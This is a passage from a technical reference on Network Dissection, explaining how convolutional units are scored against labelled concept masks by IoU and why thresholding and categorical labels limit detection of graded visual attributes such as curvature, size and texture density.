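# Network Dissection and concept-alignment scores for graded visual attributes

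## Convolutional units, concept masks and attributes that vary by degree

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed Network Dissection as a way to measure how closely single components of a trained image-processing neural network match things people have names for, such as dogs, wheels, kitchens or the colour red. The method produces a concept-alignment score, which rises as the regions where a component responds strongly coincide with the regions where a labelled thing appears. The labels mark each region as either belonging to a concept or not, but many visual properties vary by degree, such as the sharpness of a bend, the size of an object or the fineness of gravel. The score may or may not register these graded attributes.

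### Units and their receptive fields

The networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. At each position in the input, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, then adds the products and a constant to produce one output. Usually a further step replaces negative results with zero. Le (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter on a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each output of the filter depends on only 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 inputs.

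In Network Dissection, a unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, which is the output of one filter. Its activation map is the grid of values it produces for one image, with one value per position. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) use "unit" differently in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, which studies AlexNet, an early image classifier, the way a physiologist studies single brain cells. They count every position of every filter as a separate unit, which gives more than 1.5 million units for the whole network, most of them shifted copies of one another. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each repeated over a 55 × 55 grid. Under Network Dissection's definition, that layer has 96 units, and one image yields 96 activation maps of 3,025 values each.

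The receptive field of a unit, at one position of its map, is the part of the image that can affect the value there. For a plain stack of layers Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l)

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and the stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. Give the first layer a stride of 2, and the second layer's term doubles, for a width of 7. Because strides multiply, the fields soon get big: 195 pixels at the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, two later and deeper networks.

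Those widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have many more routes to the output than pixels near its edge, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve. In their analysis, the theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) measured widths by covering parts of the images that activated a unit most and recording how the activation changed. The theoretical widths ranged from 19 to 195 pixels across the layers, and the measured widths were much smaller, especially in the later layers.

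This matters for graded attributes because a unit can detect some of them only if its receptive field is large enough. When Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet simple shapes 32 pixels across, their model of curvature tuning fitted the first layer far worse than the rest because first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and most of the shapes extended past their edges. By the same logic, a unit whose receptive field is smaller than an object cannot directly detect the object's size.

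### Concept masks and their overlap with a unit

A concept mask is the set of pixels in an image that annotators labelled with a given concept. One pixel can belong to several masks, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be in the masks for cat, leg and black. In Broden, the labelled image collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection, most masks follow outlines pixel by pixel. Textures and scenes have labels only for whole images, so their masks cover the entire image.

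Comparing a unit with a mask L takes a second set of pixels, M, where the unit responds strongly. Suppose that somebody has already enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and chosen a cut-off for "strongly". Intersection over union (IoU) is then the area the two sets share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union is 1 when the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. For example, in a 6 × 6 pixel image, a dog fills a 3 × 3 square, and the unit responds strongly on another 3 × 3 square, one pixel down and one to the right. In the grid, d marks pixels with dog only, u pixels with a strong response only, and B pixels with both.

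```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  d  d  d  .  .
.  d  B  B  u  .
.  d  B  B  u  .
.  .  u  u  u  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Four pixels lie in both sets and 14 in at least one, so the IoU is 4/14, about 0.29. Misses and false alarms both lower it. If the unit responded only on the four shared pixels, the IoU would still be only 4/9, or 0.44. If it responded on every pixel in the image, the IoU would be 9/36, or 0.25, because the dog fills a quarter of the image, so an IoU is hard to judge without knowing how much area the concept takes up.

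Real scores tend to be far lower than these. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a scene-classifying VGG-16 that reaches an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes, using masks drawn by a segmentation model rather than human annotators. A simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation still separated airplane photographs from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The unit is a fairly good sign that an airplane is present, but its IoU is low because its active region matches the airplane's outline poorly.

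### Attributes that come in degrees

All of this assumes that a pixel either has the concept or lacks it. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, accept that assumption for "has a head" but reject it for "smiling", since people shown a half-smile will give inconsistent answers. In their yes/no labels for outdoor scenes, coasts and forests both lack "perspective" and highways have it. Their ranking by degree puts coasts below forests and forests below highways, so it records a difference between coasts and forests that the yes/no labels omit. They also distinguish degree from the probability that a classifier assigns, since a classifier can assign a 99% probability of "smiling" to a face with a faint smile.

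Another difference is that photographs without a dog are easy to find, but every face has an age and a pose angle. This is a problem for methods such as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which learn a concept by contrasting images that have it with images that lack it. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) raises this objection to using TCAV for continuous quantities. People can rank images by an attribute instead, but at some point two images look equally strong in it. *Just Noticeable Differences* (2015) examines where that point lies.

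Graded attributes also differ in how their values are structured. Size has an order and a true zero, so it makes sense to call one dog twice as large as another. Curvature, as Pospisil and colleagues measure it, is signed and runs from concave through straight to sharply convex. Orientation is circular, so a line at 179° is only two degrees from a line at 1°, and a response that kept rising with the angle would have to drop somewhere to return to its starting value. A monotonic response, one that only rises or only falls, therefore requires a linear variable, as Yarrow and Seriès (2015) point out in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*. They add that linear quantities such as luminance are distributed very unevenly in nature. An ordinary collection of photographs will therefore probably contain many examples of some values and hardly any of others.

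Texture density is even harder to represent with a mask, because a single pixel has no density. Density is the number of elements per unit area in a region, and it can depend on which region is chosen. Five dots in a 10 × 10 window make 0.05 dots per pixel, but a 4 × 4 window around the same central pixel might contain two of them, which makes 0.125. Size poses a milder form of the problem, since it is a property of the whole dog rather than of individual pixels. A mask can mark the region but can't record the value of either attribute.

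### How units respond to a degree

Suppose five images show the same outline with an increasingly sharp bend, from 0 (straight) to 1 (the sharpest in the set), and each unit produces one activation per image. The values in this table are invented.

| Curvature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp unit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Switch unit | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tuned unit | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
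| Unit A | 6 | 15 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| Unit B | 6 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| A minus B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A ramp unit's response rises steadily with the attribute, so the curvature can be recovered from the activation. A response that falls steadily works just as well, with the sign flipped. A switch unit is off below some value and fully on above it, so it only separates gentle bends from sharp ones. A tuned unit responds most to one value and less to values on either side. A plot of any of these units' responses against curvature is called a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience.

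A response of 4 from the tuned unit is ambiguous because it could mean a curvature of 0.25 or 0.75. *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* makes this point about real cells. A cell that peaks in the middle of a scale gives nearly equal responses to two stimuli on opposite sides of the peak, however different they are, while a monotonic cell's response indicates the position on the scale. Tuned units are still useful for telling two very similar values apart. The steep flanks of the curve are informative for this, while the flat peak contributes nothing by the measure Yarrow and Seriès use for fine discrimination. They also find that the peak can be the best-represented value when there are few neurons and a lot of noise. They warn against identifying a neuron with the stimulus that drives it hardest.

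Their formulas for the two smooth kinds of curve are useful for seeing how the categories relate:

- tuned: f(s) = b + m · exp(−(s − c)² / 2w²)
- monotonic: f(s) = b + m / (1 + exp(−(s − c) / w))

Here s is the value of the attribute, b the baseline response, m the height of the rise, c the centre and w the width. The monotonic formula covers both ramps and switches, which are better treated as ends of a continuum. On a scale from −1 to 1, with b = 1, m = 40, c = 0 and w = 0.1, the response climbs from 5.8 at s = −0.2 to 36.2 at s = 0.2. About three quarters of the rise happens within a fifth of the scale, so the unit is close to a switch. With w = 0.5, the same climb takes the entire scale, and the unit looks much more like a ramp.

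The measured shape of a unit's response also depends on the range of values tested. The responses of one AlexNet unit, which Pospisil and colleagues call Conv2-113, fit a tuned curve that peaks at sharp convex bends pointing to the upper left. Such a curve only rises below its peak, so an experimenter who tested only gentler bends in that position would probably report a ramp.

The values for units A and B don't rise, fall or peak in any orderly way, so somebody checking units one at a time would likely pass over both. Subtracting B from A, though, gives a perfect ramp, so the two units together carry the attribute even though neither does alone. In this made-up but ordinary case, both units also respond to the contrast of the edge, which is high in the second and fourth images, and the subtraction cancels that response.

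Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a concept will often align with a combination of several units, but they scored single units because they wanted to know how cleanly a network separates concepts into its individual units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports a case between the two extremes. It examined AlexNet's 1,000 output units with photographs of one to seven objects. In 48 units, activation rose with the number of objects, and in 13 it fell, at least across large groups of photographs. To estimate the number in a given picture, however, the experimenters trained another small network on all 61 units together.

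The claim that a unit "detects curvature" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that the unit responds to the attribute at all, as the ramp, switch and tuned units in the table all do. It can also mean that the unit's response tracks the attribute's degree. The ramp's response does so throughout, the tuned unit's does so only when each side of its peak is considered separately, and the switch's only distinguishes low from high. Finally, it can mean that this unit carries the attribute by itself rather than sharing it with many others. Row A alone can't establish that. Doing so requires a test that combines units, such as Net2Vec, which learns a weight for every unit in a layer and compares the weighted sum with the best single unit.

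## How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as a crude segmentation model, a program that marks the pixels belonging to a given concept, although the units were not trained to do this. Network Dissection measures how well each unit marks every concept in a large labelled collection and names the unit after the concept it marks best. The method only runs images through a finished network, so it requires no further training and works on any convolutional layer.

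In 2017, Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, among other networks. Most were trained to classify either objects in ImageNet photographs or scenes in the Places dataset. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, but the scoring procedure is still used, with some changes.

### Broden's images and labels

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, merges labels from five existing collections and adds colour names that software assigned to every pixel.

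| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Area of a label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outline | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outline | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outline | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels | Software |

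These counts add up to 1,376, but the stated total is 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues don't explain the difference, but perhaps some words count in more than one category. To get one concept per English word, they merged synonyms, excluded 29 overly general terms (such as "machine" for a car) and ignored position words such as "left" and "top". They kept only labels with at least ten images.

A mask can't record an object's size or a texture's density, and Broden's labels don't either. Texture labels name a kind of pattern, so a chessboard and a finely checked shirt could both be "chequered", although the shirt's squares are far denser. Broden divides the continuous scale of colour into eleven names, so two nearly identical shades on either side of the boundary between blue and green are scored as if they were as different as blue and red.

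Broden has no shape concepts, so when *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) compared Network Dissection with a method that needs no concept labels, it could compare them only on texture. For the label-free method, the researchers repainted photographs in various textures, made pairs of images that shared either an outline or a texture, and measured how strongly each unit's responses correlated across the pairs. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units, they attributed 349 units to shape and 692 to texture. Network Dissection found 499 texture units in the same network, including units for materials and colours.

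The absolute numbers from both methods depend on their settings, so 349 isn't a count of shape detectors that Network Dissection missed. The two methods did agree that networks limited to smaller patches of the image generally had more texture units. So a network can probably carry a good deal of information about shape without any unit getting a shape label.

### From an activation map to a label

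The procedure starts by passing every Broden image x through the network and storing the activation map Aₖ(x) of each unit k. Pooling the values from every position of every map gives the distribution of the unit's activations, aₖ. The threshold Tₖ is the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of those positions:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

On a 14 × 14 map, such as those in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, this averages about one position per image. Each unit has its own threshold, so units with large activations have no advantage over units with small ones.

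The map then has to reach the size of the concept mask. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages, enlarges Aₖ(x) to Sₖ(x). Each original value sits at the centre of the receptive field it came from. The region of strong response is

Mₖ(x) = the pixels where Sₖ(x) ≥ Tₖ

Thresholding makes the unit's response binary. A pixel where the activation barely reaches the threshold counts as much as one where it is several times higher, and any activation below the threshold counts as no response.

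If the network has already replaced negative values with zero, a unit that rises above zero at fewer than 0.5% of positions gets a threshold of 0. Because the rule uses "≥", it then selects every pixel. The 2020 version avoids this by using a strict ">" instead.

The concept mask L_c(x) is already binary. The score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union across the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

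Both sums run only over images with at least one label in the same category as c, because the source collections labelled different things. A photograph without object labels may still contain a dog, and a response to that dog shouldn't count as a false alarm. In this invented example, three photographs have object labels and the fourth has none.

| Photograph | Active pixels | Dog pixels | In both | In at least one |
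|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 4 (no object labels) | 800 | unknown | omitted | omitted |

The score is 400/4,500, or 0.089. Averaging the IoUs of the three photographs (0.4, 0 and 0) would give 0.133. The second photograph, in which the unit didn't respond to a large dog, accounts for most of the union. Without it, the score would be 400/1,500, or 0.27. Large instances of a concept therefore affect the score more than small ones, even though size isn't a concept in Broden.

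For textures, the restriction leaves only the photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset, so a unit could respond to fences and tiled floors in all the other images without changing its "chequered" score. Because a texture mask fills the whole photograph, a unit that responds to only small parts of it will score poorly.

A unit may overlap with several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the label with the highest IoU. Suppose a unit responds to strongly curved edges, and its active regions overlap somewhat with wheels, plates and arches. It gets the label of whichever overlaps most, and the results omit the other two, which might have led someone to suspect curvature.

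In the last step, a unit counts as a detector for its top concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. A unit scoring 0.041 is therefore a detector and one scoring 0.039 is not, while units scoring 0.05 and 0.25 count equally. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. A layer with three airplane detectors and two dog detectors has five detectors but only two unique ones.

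By this count, ResNet ranked first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. Colour and texture detectors dominated AlexNet's early layers, while object and part detectors became more common in the last one. Networks trained on unlabelled data, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contains no colour.

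### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on Places. For each unit, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The phrase came either from Network Dissection or from people who had described the same units for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, and the crowdworkers didn't know which.

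The comparison covers only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version published in a journal in 2018, also splits the results by kind of concept. The table gives the share of descriptions that raters accepted, from the first convolutional layer (conv1) to the last (conv5).

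| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions | Network Dissection | Human, texture units only | Network Dissection, texture units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 68% | 26% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 81% | 58% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 83% | 42% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 81% | 54% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 96% | 39% |

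The labels are much better in the last layer than in the first, conv1, where fewer than half of them satisfied the raters. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result to Broden, because its colours and textures can match a good interpretation for only a minority of conv1 units. They also report that "shapes and textures" emerge in the lower layers. Broden has no shape labels, so some of the units there could only get a wrong or vague label.

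The overall improvement also masks weaker results for texture units. At conv5, people agreed almost unanimously on what the 23 texture units had in common, but Network Dissection's labels for them did far worse than its labels for object units, which reached 75%. Although the group is small, texture is the category closest to several of the graded attributes this report covers.

Some individual mismatches are more informative than the percentages. People called one conv4 unit "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Crosswalks have parallel stripes, so the labels overlap, but "crosswalk" names one kind of thing with that geometric property instead of the property itself. People called another conv4 unit "windows", and Network Dissection labelled it "chequered".

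A similar problem can arise when the label looks right. Bau and colleagues' project page shows GoogLeNet's unit 759 among the examples for "airplane", with an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cut-off. In the paper, they describe the same unit as responding to white ellipsoids and jets. If it responds to a pale, elongated, rounded shape, "airplane" is the nearest available label. The score would be equally high whether the unit responds to airplanes as such or to a shape most of them share.

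Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out a weakness of the rating task in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Raters who see only a unit's strongest responses can judge how often the concept is present when the unit is active, but not how often the unit is inactive when the concept is present. In their example, a unit that responds to dogs and cats is tested on six pictures of animals. "Pet" and "animal" both score perfectly on the strongest responses, because every picture that activates the unit shows a pet, which is also an animal. IoU gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5, because it also counts the animal pictures that don't activate the unit.

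Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by making a correct set of labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. IoU was one of only five that passed, so in this respect it is sounder than the human check on it. However, they regard passing as a minimum requirement, and their tests vary which inputs have a concept, not how much of it they have. Graded attributes add a further difficulty for the human check, because the 15 strongest responses it uses come from the top end of a tuning curve, where a ramp unit and a switch unit could look identical.

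### What a low score means

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the story of Network Dissection more impressive than its details. Even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and he considers the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and unexplained. In ResNet, the most interpretable network by Bau and colleagues' count, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". He concludes that the evidence that single units store concepts is very weak.

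The figures on the project page support his first point. Its 30 selected units, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but leaves the networks in the same order. That is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether the label on a single unit with a score of 0.05 is right.

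An IoU of 0.3 is not as low as it sounds, however. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 was trained to outline objects and parts, yet its mean IoU was only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. Those averages cover hundreds of classes, many of them presumably rare, so they aren't directly comparable with the best examples from a network. They do suggest that a unit's IoU shouldn't be judged against 1. A unit can also be a good sign that a concept is present even if it outlines the concept poorly, as with the VGG-16 airplane unit that had an IoU of 9.0%.

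Bau and colleagues caution in the 2017 paper that the method works only as well as its dataset, and that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if the concept is obvious to a person. A low score can therefore mean that the unit has no clear meaning, or that its meaning isn't on the list. A unit that tracks curvature would probably score low however faithfully it does so, and a high score would probably mean that some labelled object happens to be curved in the right way.

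### The 2018 and 2020 versions

The 2018 journal version kept the scoring procedure, including both thresholds. It added a newer network (DenseNet), a network trained to write captions, and experiments on how units change when a network learns a new task. In one experiment, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the share of positions that count as a strong response, from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer object detectors at stricter settings, and at looser settings more units got labels for generic colours and textures. For example, one unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but both matched "brown" best when the threshold was loose. A label therefore describes a unit at one level of response and may not fit it at another.

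The paper also lists several possible biases. Broden lacks concepts that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. Some units may respond to something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so score badly on "chair". The method misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. Enlarged activation maps may be misaligned by a few pixels, and counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

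The 2020 version changed the scoring itself.

| | 2017 and 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions above the threshold | 0.5% | 1% |
| Images | Broden | Held-out Places images, or images from a generator |
| Source of masks | Mostly human annotators | Mostly a segmentation model |
| Categories | Scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colours | Objects, parts, materials, colours |
| Stated number of concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
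| Cut-off for a detector | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A segmentation model can label any image, so the newer version doesn't have to skip images from collections that lack a category, but the model's errors end up in the masks. Most of the additional concepts are parts, because Bau and colleagues divided each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves. This restores some of the information about position that Broden had dropped, but texture is no longer a category and colour still has only eleven names. The newer version is therefore less suitable for studying texture density. Because its active area is twice as large and its masks come from a different source, an IoU of 0.05 in one version isn't equivalent to 0.05 in the other, and a reported score should include the version and the threshold.

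Other researchers have adjusted the procedure too. *Net2Vec* (2018) keeps the 0.5% threshold but applies it before enlarging the map. It also picks the best unit for a concept on one set of images and reports its score on another, a split the 2017 procedure doesn't make. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes an extension that replaces the single winning label with a logical combination of concepts. The search starts from the best single labels and repeatedly combines them with others, keeping the combinations with the highest IoU. The curved-edge unit above might get the label "wheel or plate or arch", which would preserve the clue but still not include a value for curvature. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* applies an adapted form of Network Dissection to models of voxels, small volumes of the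 brain in a scan.

Freiesleben objected in 2023 that a unit's overlap with a concept doesn't establish that the network uses the unit for that concept. He cites a 2018 follow-up in which removing units reduced performance on a class by only about 8% on average. In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues got much larger effects by forcing the most important units for each class to output zero. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed.

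But they had chosen those units for their effect on the class, so the result is better evidence that a class depends on a few units than that the units' labels are correct. Their test on a generator, a network that produces images, bears more directly on Freiesleben's objection. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" from a generator that produces pictures of churches. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact, with walls and windows appearing where trees had been.

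In a generator trained on kitchens, unit 314 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues compared its peak activation in 800 images with windows covering more than 5% of the picture and 800 images without such large windows. A single activation threshold separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy. Window area and activation both vary by degree, but the test divides each in two, so it doesn't show whether activation rises steadily with window size or only switches on for large windows.

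## What thresholding and naming do to a graded response

Network Dissection makes two yes/no divisions before it computes a score. The 0.5% threshold divides a unit's activations into strong and weak, and the labels divide each image's pixels into those that have a concept and those that lack it. For a graded attribute, some consequences of these divisions follow from arithmetic, whatever the network has learned. The calculations in the next three subsections are this reference's own and use idealised units, and evidence from real networks follows them.

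### The limit that area sets on IoU

Suppose a unit's active region covers a share m of all pixels and a concept covers a share p. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller region, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(m, p) / max(m, p)

The threshold sets m, the fraction of pixels in a unit's mask, at about 0.005. For a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is therefore 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. A unit must exceed 0.04 to count as a detector, so no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% or more, however well it responds. The same is true of concepts that cover 0.02% or less, where the highest possible IoU is 0.0002/0.005 = 0.04.

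Colours come close to the upper limit. Every Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%, and its best possible score is 0.055. A unit for such a colour would miss the cut-off if slightly more than a quarter of its active pixels fell on other colours. A colour that covers only 2% of the pixels could reach 0.25, so a unit for a rare colour can pass the cut-off much more easily than a unit for a common one.

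A low IoU can still be informative if it is close to the maximum possible. If a unit's activations were unrelated to a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, the expected IoU would be about 0.005, a tenth of the maximum of 0.05.

The share m can differ from 0.005 because the threshold comes from all of Broden, while the score uses only images with labels in the concept's category. If only a quarter of the images had those labels, and all of a unit's strong responses fell in that quarter, m would be 0.02 and the ceiling for a common concept would be four times as high.

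Enlarging the activation map also shifts m slightly. With bilinear interpolation, an isolated peak surrounded by zeros produces an active region of about 0.6 grid cells at twice the threshold and about 2.7 cells at ten times the threshold. The size of the active region therefore depends weakly on the height of the response, but also on neighbouring activations.

### Why a ramp and a switch score the same

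If an attribute's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the pixels, a concept called "top 10%" covers every value above 0.9. A ramp unit's strongest 0.5% of activations occur at values above 0.995. All of these activations lie inside the concept, so the IoU is 0.005/0.1 = 0.05.

A switch unit that follows the S-shaped formula given earlier, with its jump at 0.5, has an almost flat response above the jump. The response still rises slightly, so the strongest 0.5% of its activations also occur at values above 0.995. The unit therefore has the same active pixels and the same score as the ramp.

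This happens because the threshold is a percentile, so which pixels pass it depends only on how the unit's activations rank them. Any response that always increases with the attribute produces the same ranking. The ranking can even be wrong over most of the scale. A unit that responded erratically to values below 0.995, but always more weakly than to the values above it, would also score 0.05.

Moving the threshold doesn't break the tie. Both units would score 1 if the strongest 10% of activations counted, and 0.2 if the strongest half did.

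A switch with a perfectly flat top is an exception, because no threshold has exactly 0.5% of the switch's activations above it. If the threshold equals the plateau value, the 2017 rule ("≥") selects the whole upper half of the scale and gives a score of 0.2, while the 2020 rule (">") selects nothing. Exact ties above zero are probably rare in real activations.

### How the names divide the scale

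Broden has no label like "top 10%" for a graded attribute, but someone could add such labels by dividing the attribute's scale into bins and naming each one. With ten equal bins, the ramp unit scores 0.05 for the highest bin. A tuned unit that peaks in the middle of a bin, at 0.45 for example, also scores 0.05 for that bin.

A tuned unit that peaks at 0.5, on the boundary between two bins, is just as selective as the unit that peaks at 0.45 but scores lower. Half of its active region falls in each bin, so its IoU with either one is 0.0025/0.1025, or 0.024, and it gets no label.

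With perfectly precise units this would be uncommon, since only about 3% of possible peak positions are close enough to a boundary. But real units are noisier, and with ten bins, a unit counts as a detector only if at least 81% of its active region falls in a single bin. A unit whose strong responses spread over a few neighbouring values could easily fall below that threshold.

The number of bins matters even more. With B equal bins, the best possible score is 0.005B when B is at most 200 and 200/B when B is larger.

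| Number of names | Share of pixels per name | Best possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.015 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.04 |

If a dataset divided all its pixels equally among "small", "medium" and "large", no unit in any network would count as a size detector. With ten equal categories, a unit whose activation rises steadily with size would barely qualify as a detector, and with 200 it would score perfectly. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the dataset's labels divide the scale.

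These figures are for an attribute that has a value at every pixel. If curvature were defined only at edges, and edges made up a tenth of the pixels, the most sharply curved third of the edge pixels would cover 3.3% of all pixels, and a unit's IoU with them could reach 0.15.

### Joining concepts with logical formulas

If one name covers too little of what a unit responds to, the unit can be given several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced the logical formulas mentioned earlier, which join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It kept the 0.5% threshold and applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places.

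Network Dissection labels unit 106 of this network "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, reaches 0.17 and suggests that the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Another unit's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret this unit as a detector of vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. The formula is a good clue to a geometric property, but a person still has to work out what the three objects have in common.

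Formulas help less when the concepts are bins on a scale. For the tuned unit that peaks at 0.5, "fifth bin OR sixth bin" covers the whole active region, but it also covers 20% of all pixels, so the IoU is 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, barely above the 0.024 for one bin. OR is more useful when the bins are narrower than the active region. With 400 bins, the ramp's active region fills the top two, and joining them raises the IoU from 0.5 to 1.

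A decomposition by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, makes it easier to see why. They rewrite the score as

IoU = I / (|M| + E)

where I is the number of active pixels that the formula covers, |M| is the number of active pixels in total, and E is the number of inactive pixels that the formula covers. Adding a bin with OR increases both I and E, so the score goes up only if the ratio of the two increases is greater than the current IoU.

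Joining two concepts with AND removes pixels that have only one of them. Bins on one scale share no pixels, so "fifth bin AND sixth bin" is empty, and "fifth bin AND NOT sixth bin" is just the fifth bin. OR is therefore the only useful way to combine bins on the same scale.

OR can't express the order of the bins. The search treats "fifth bin OR sixth bin" and "first bin OR ninth bin" as the same kind of formula, and shuffling the names of the bins would leave every score unchanged. A formula also can't represent that a unit responds more strongly to the sixth bin than to the fifth.

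Mu and Andreas applied the method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Because such networks often rely on how many words the two sentences share, which is a graded quantity, Mu and Andreas defined four concepts for an overlap of more than 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%.

These cut-offs are nested (a pair with more than 75% overlap also has more than 50%), so the concepts preserve some order. A formula could pick out a band, such as "more than 25% AND NOT more than 50%". One unit's formula included "more than 75%". But any activation above zero counted as a response, so the result doesn't show whether the unit responds more to an overlap of 95% than to one of 80%.

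Longer formulas also score higher almost by construction, because the search has more candidates. In the image network, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Mu and Andreas take the increase as evidence that the formulas capture real behaviour that single labels miss. They inspected 128 units by hand and found a meaningful combination of concepts in 69%. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts, so a higher IoU doesn't guarantee a coherent explanation.

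Formulas of different lengths therefore aren't comparable by IoU alone. Even at the same length, the usual search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length, and found that 10–40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best when concepts overlapped. Their algorithm still takes binary masks for both the unit and the concepts, so it compares only whether each is present at a location, not how strongly.

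### Labelling five ranges of activation

Formulas make the names more detailed but still use a single threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges using K-Means, an algorithm that groups numbers around a chosen number of averages. They then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range, counting a pixel as active only if its activation fell inside that range.

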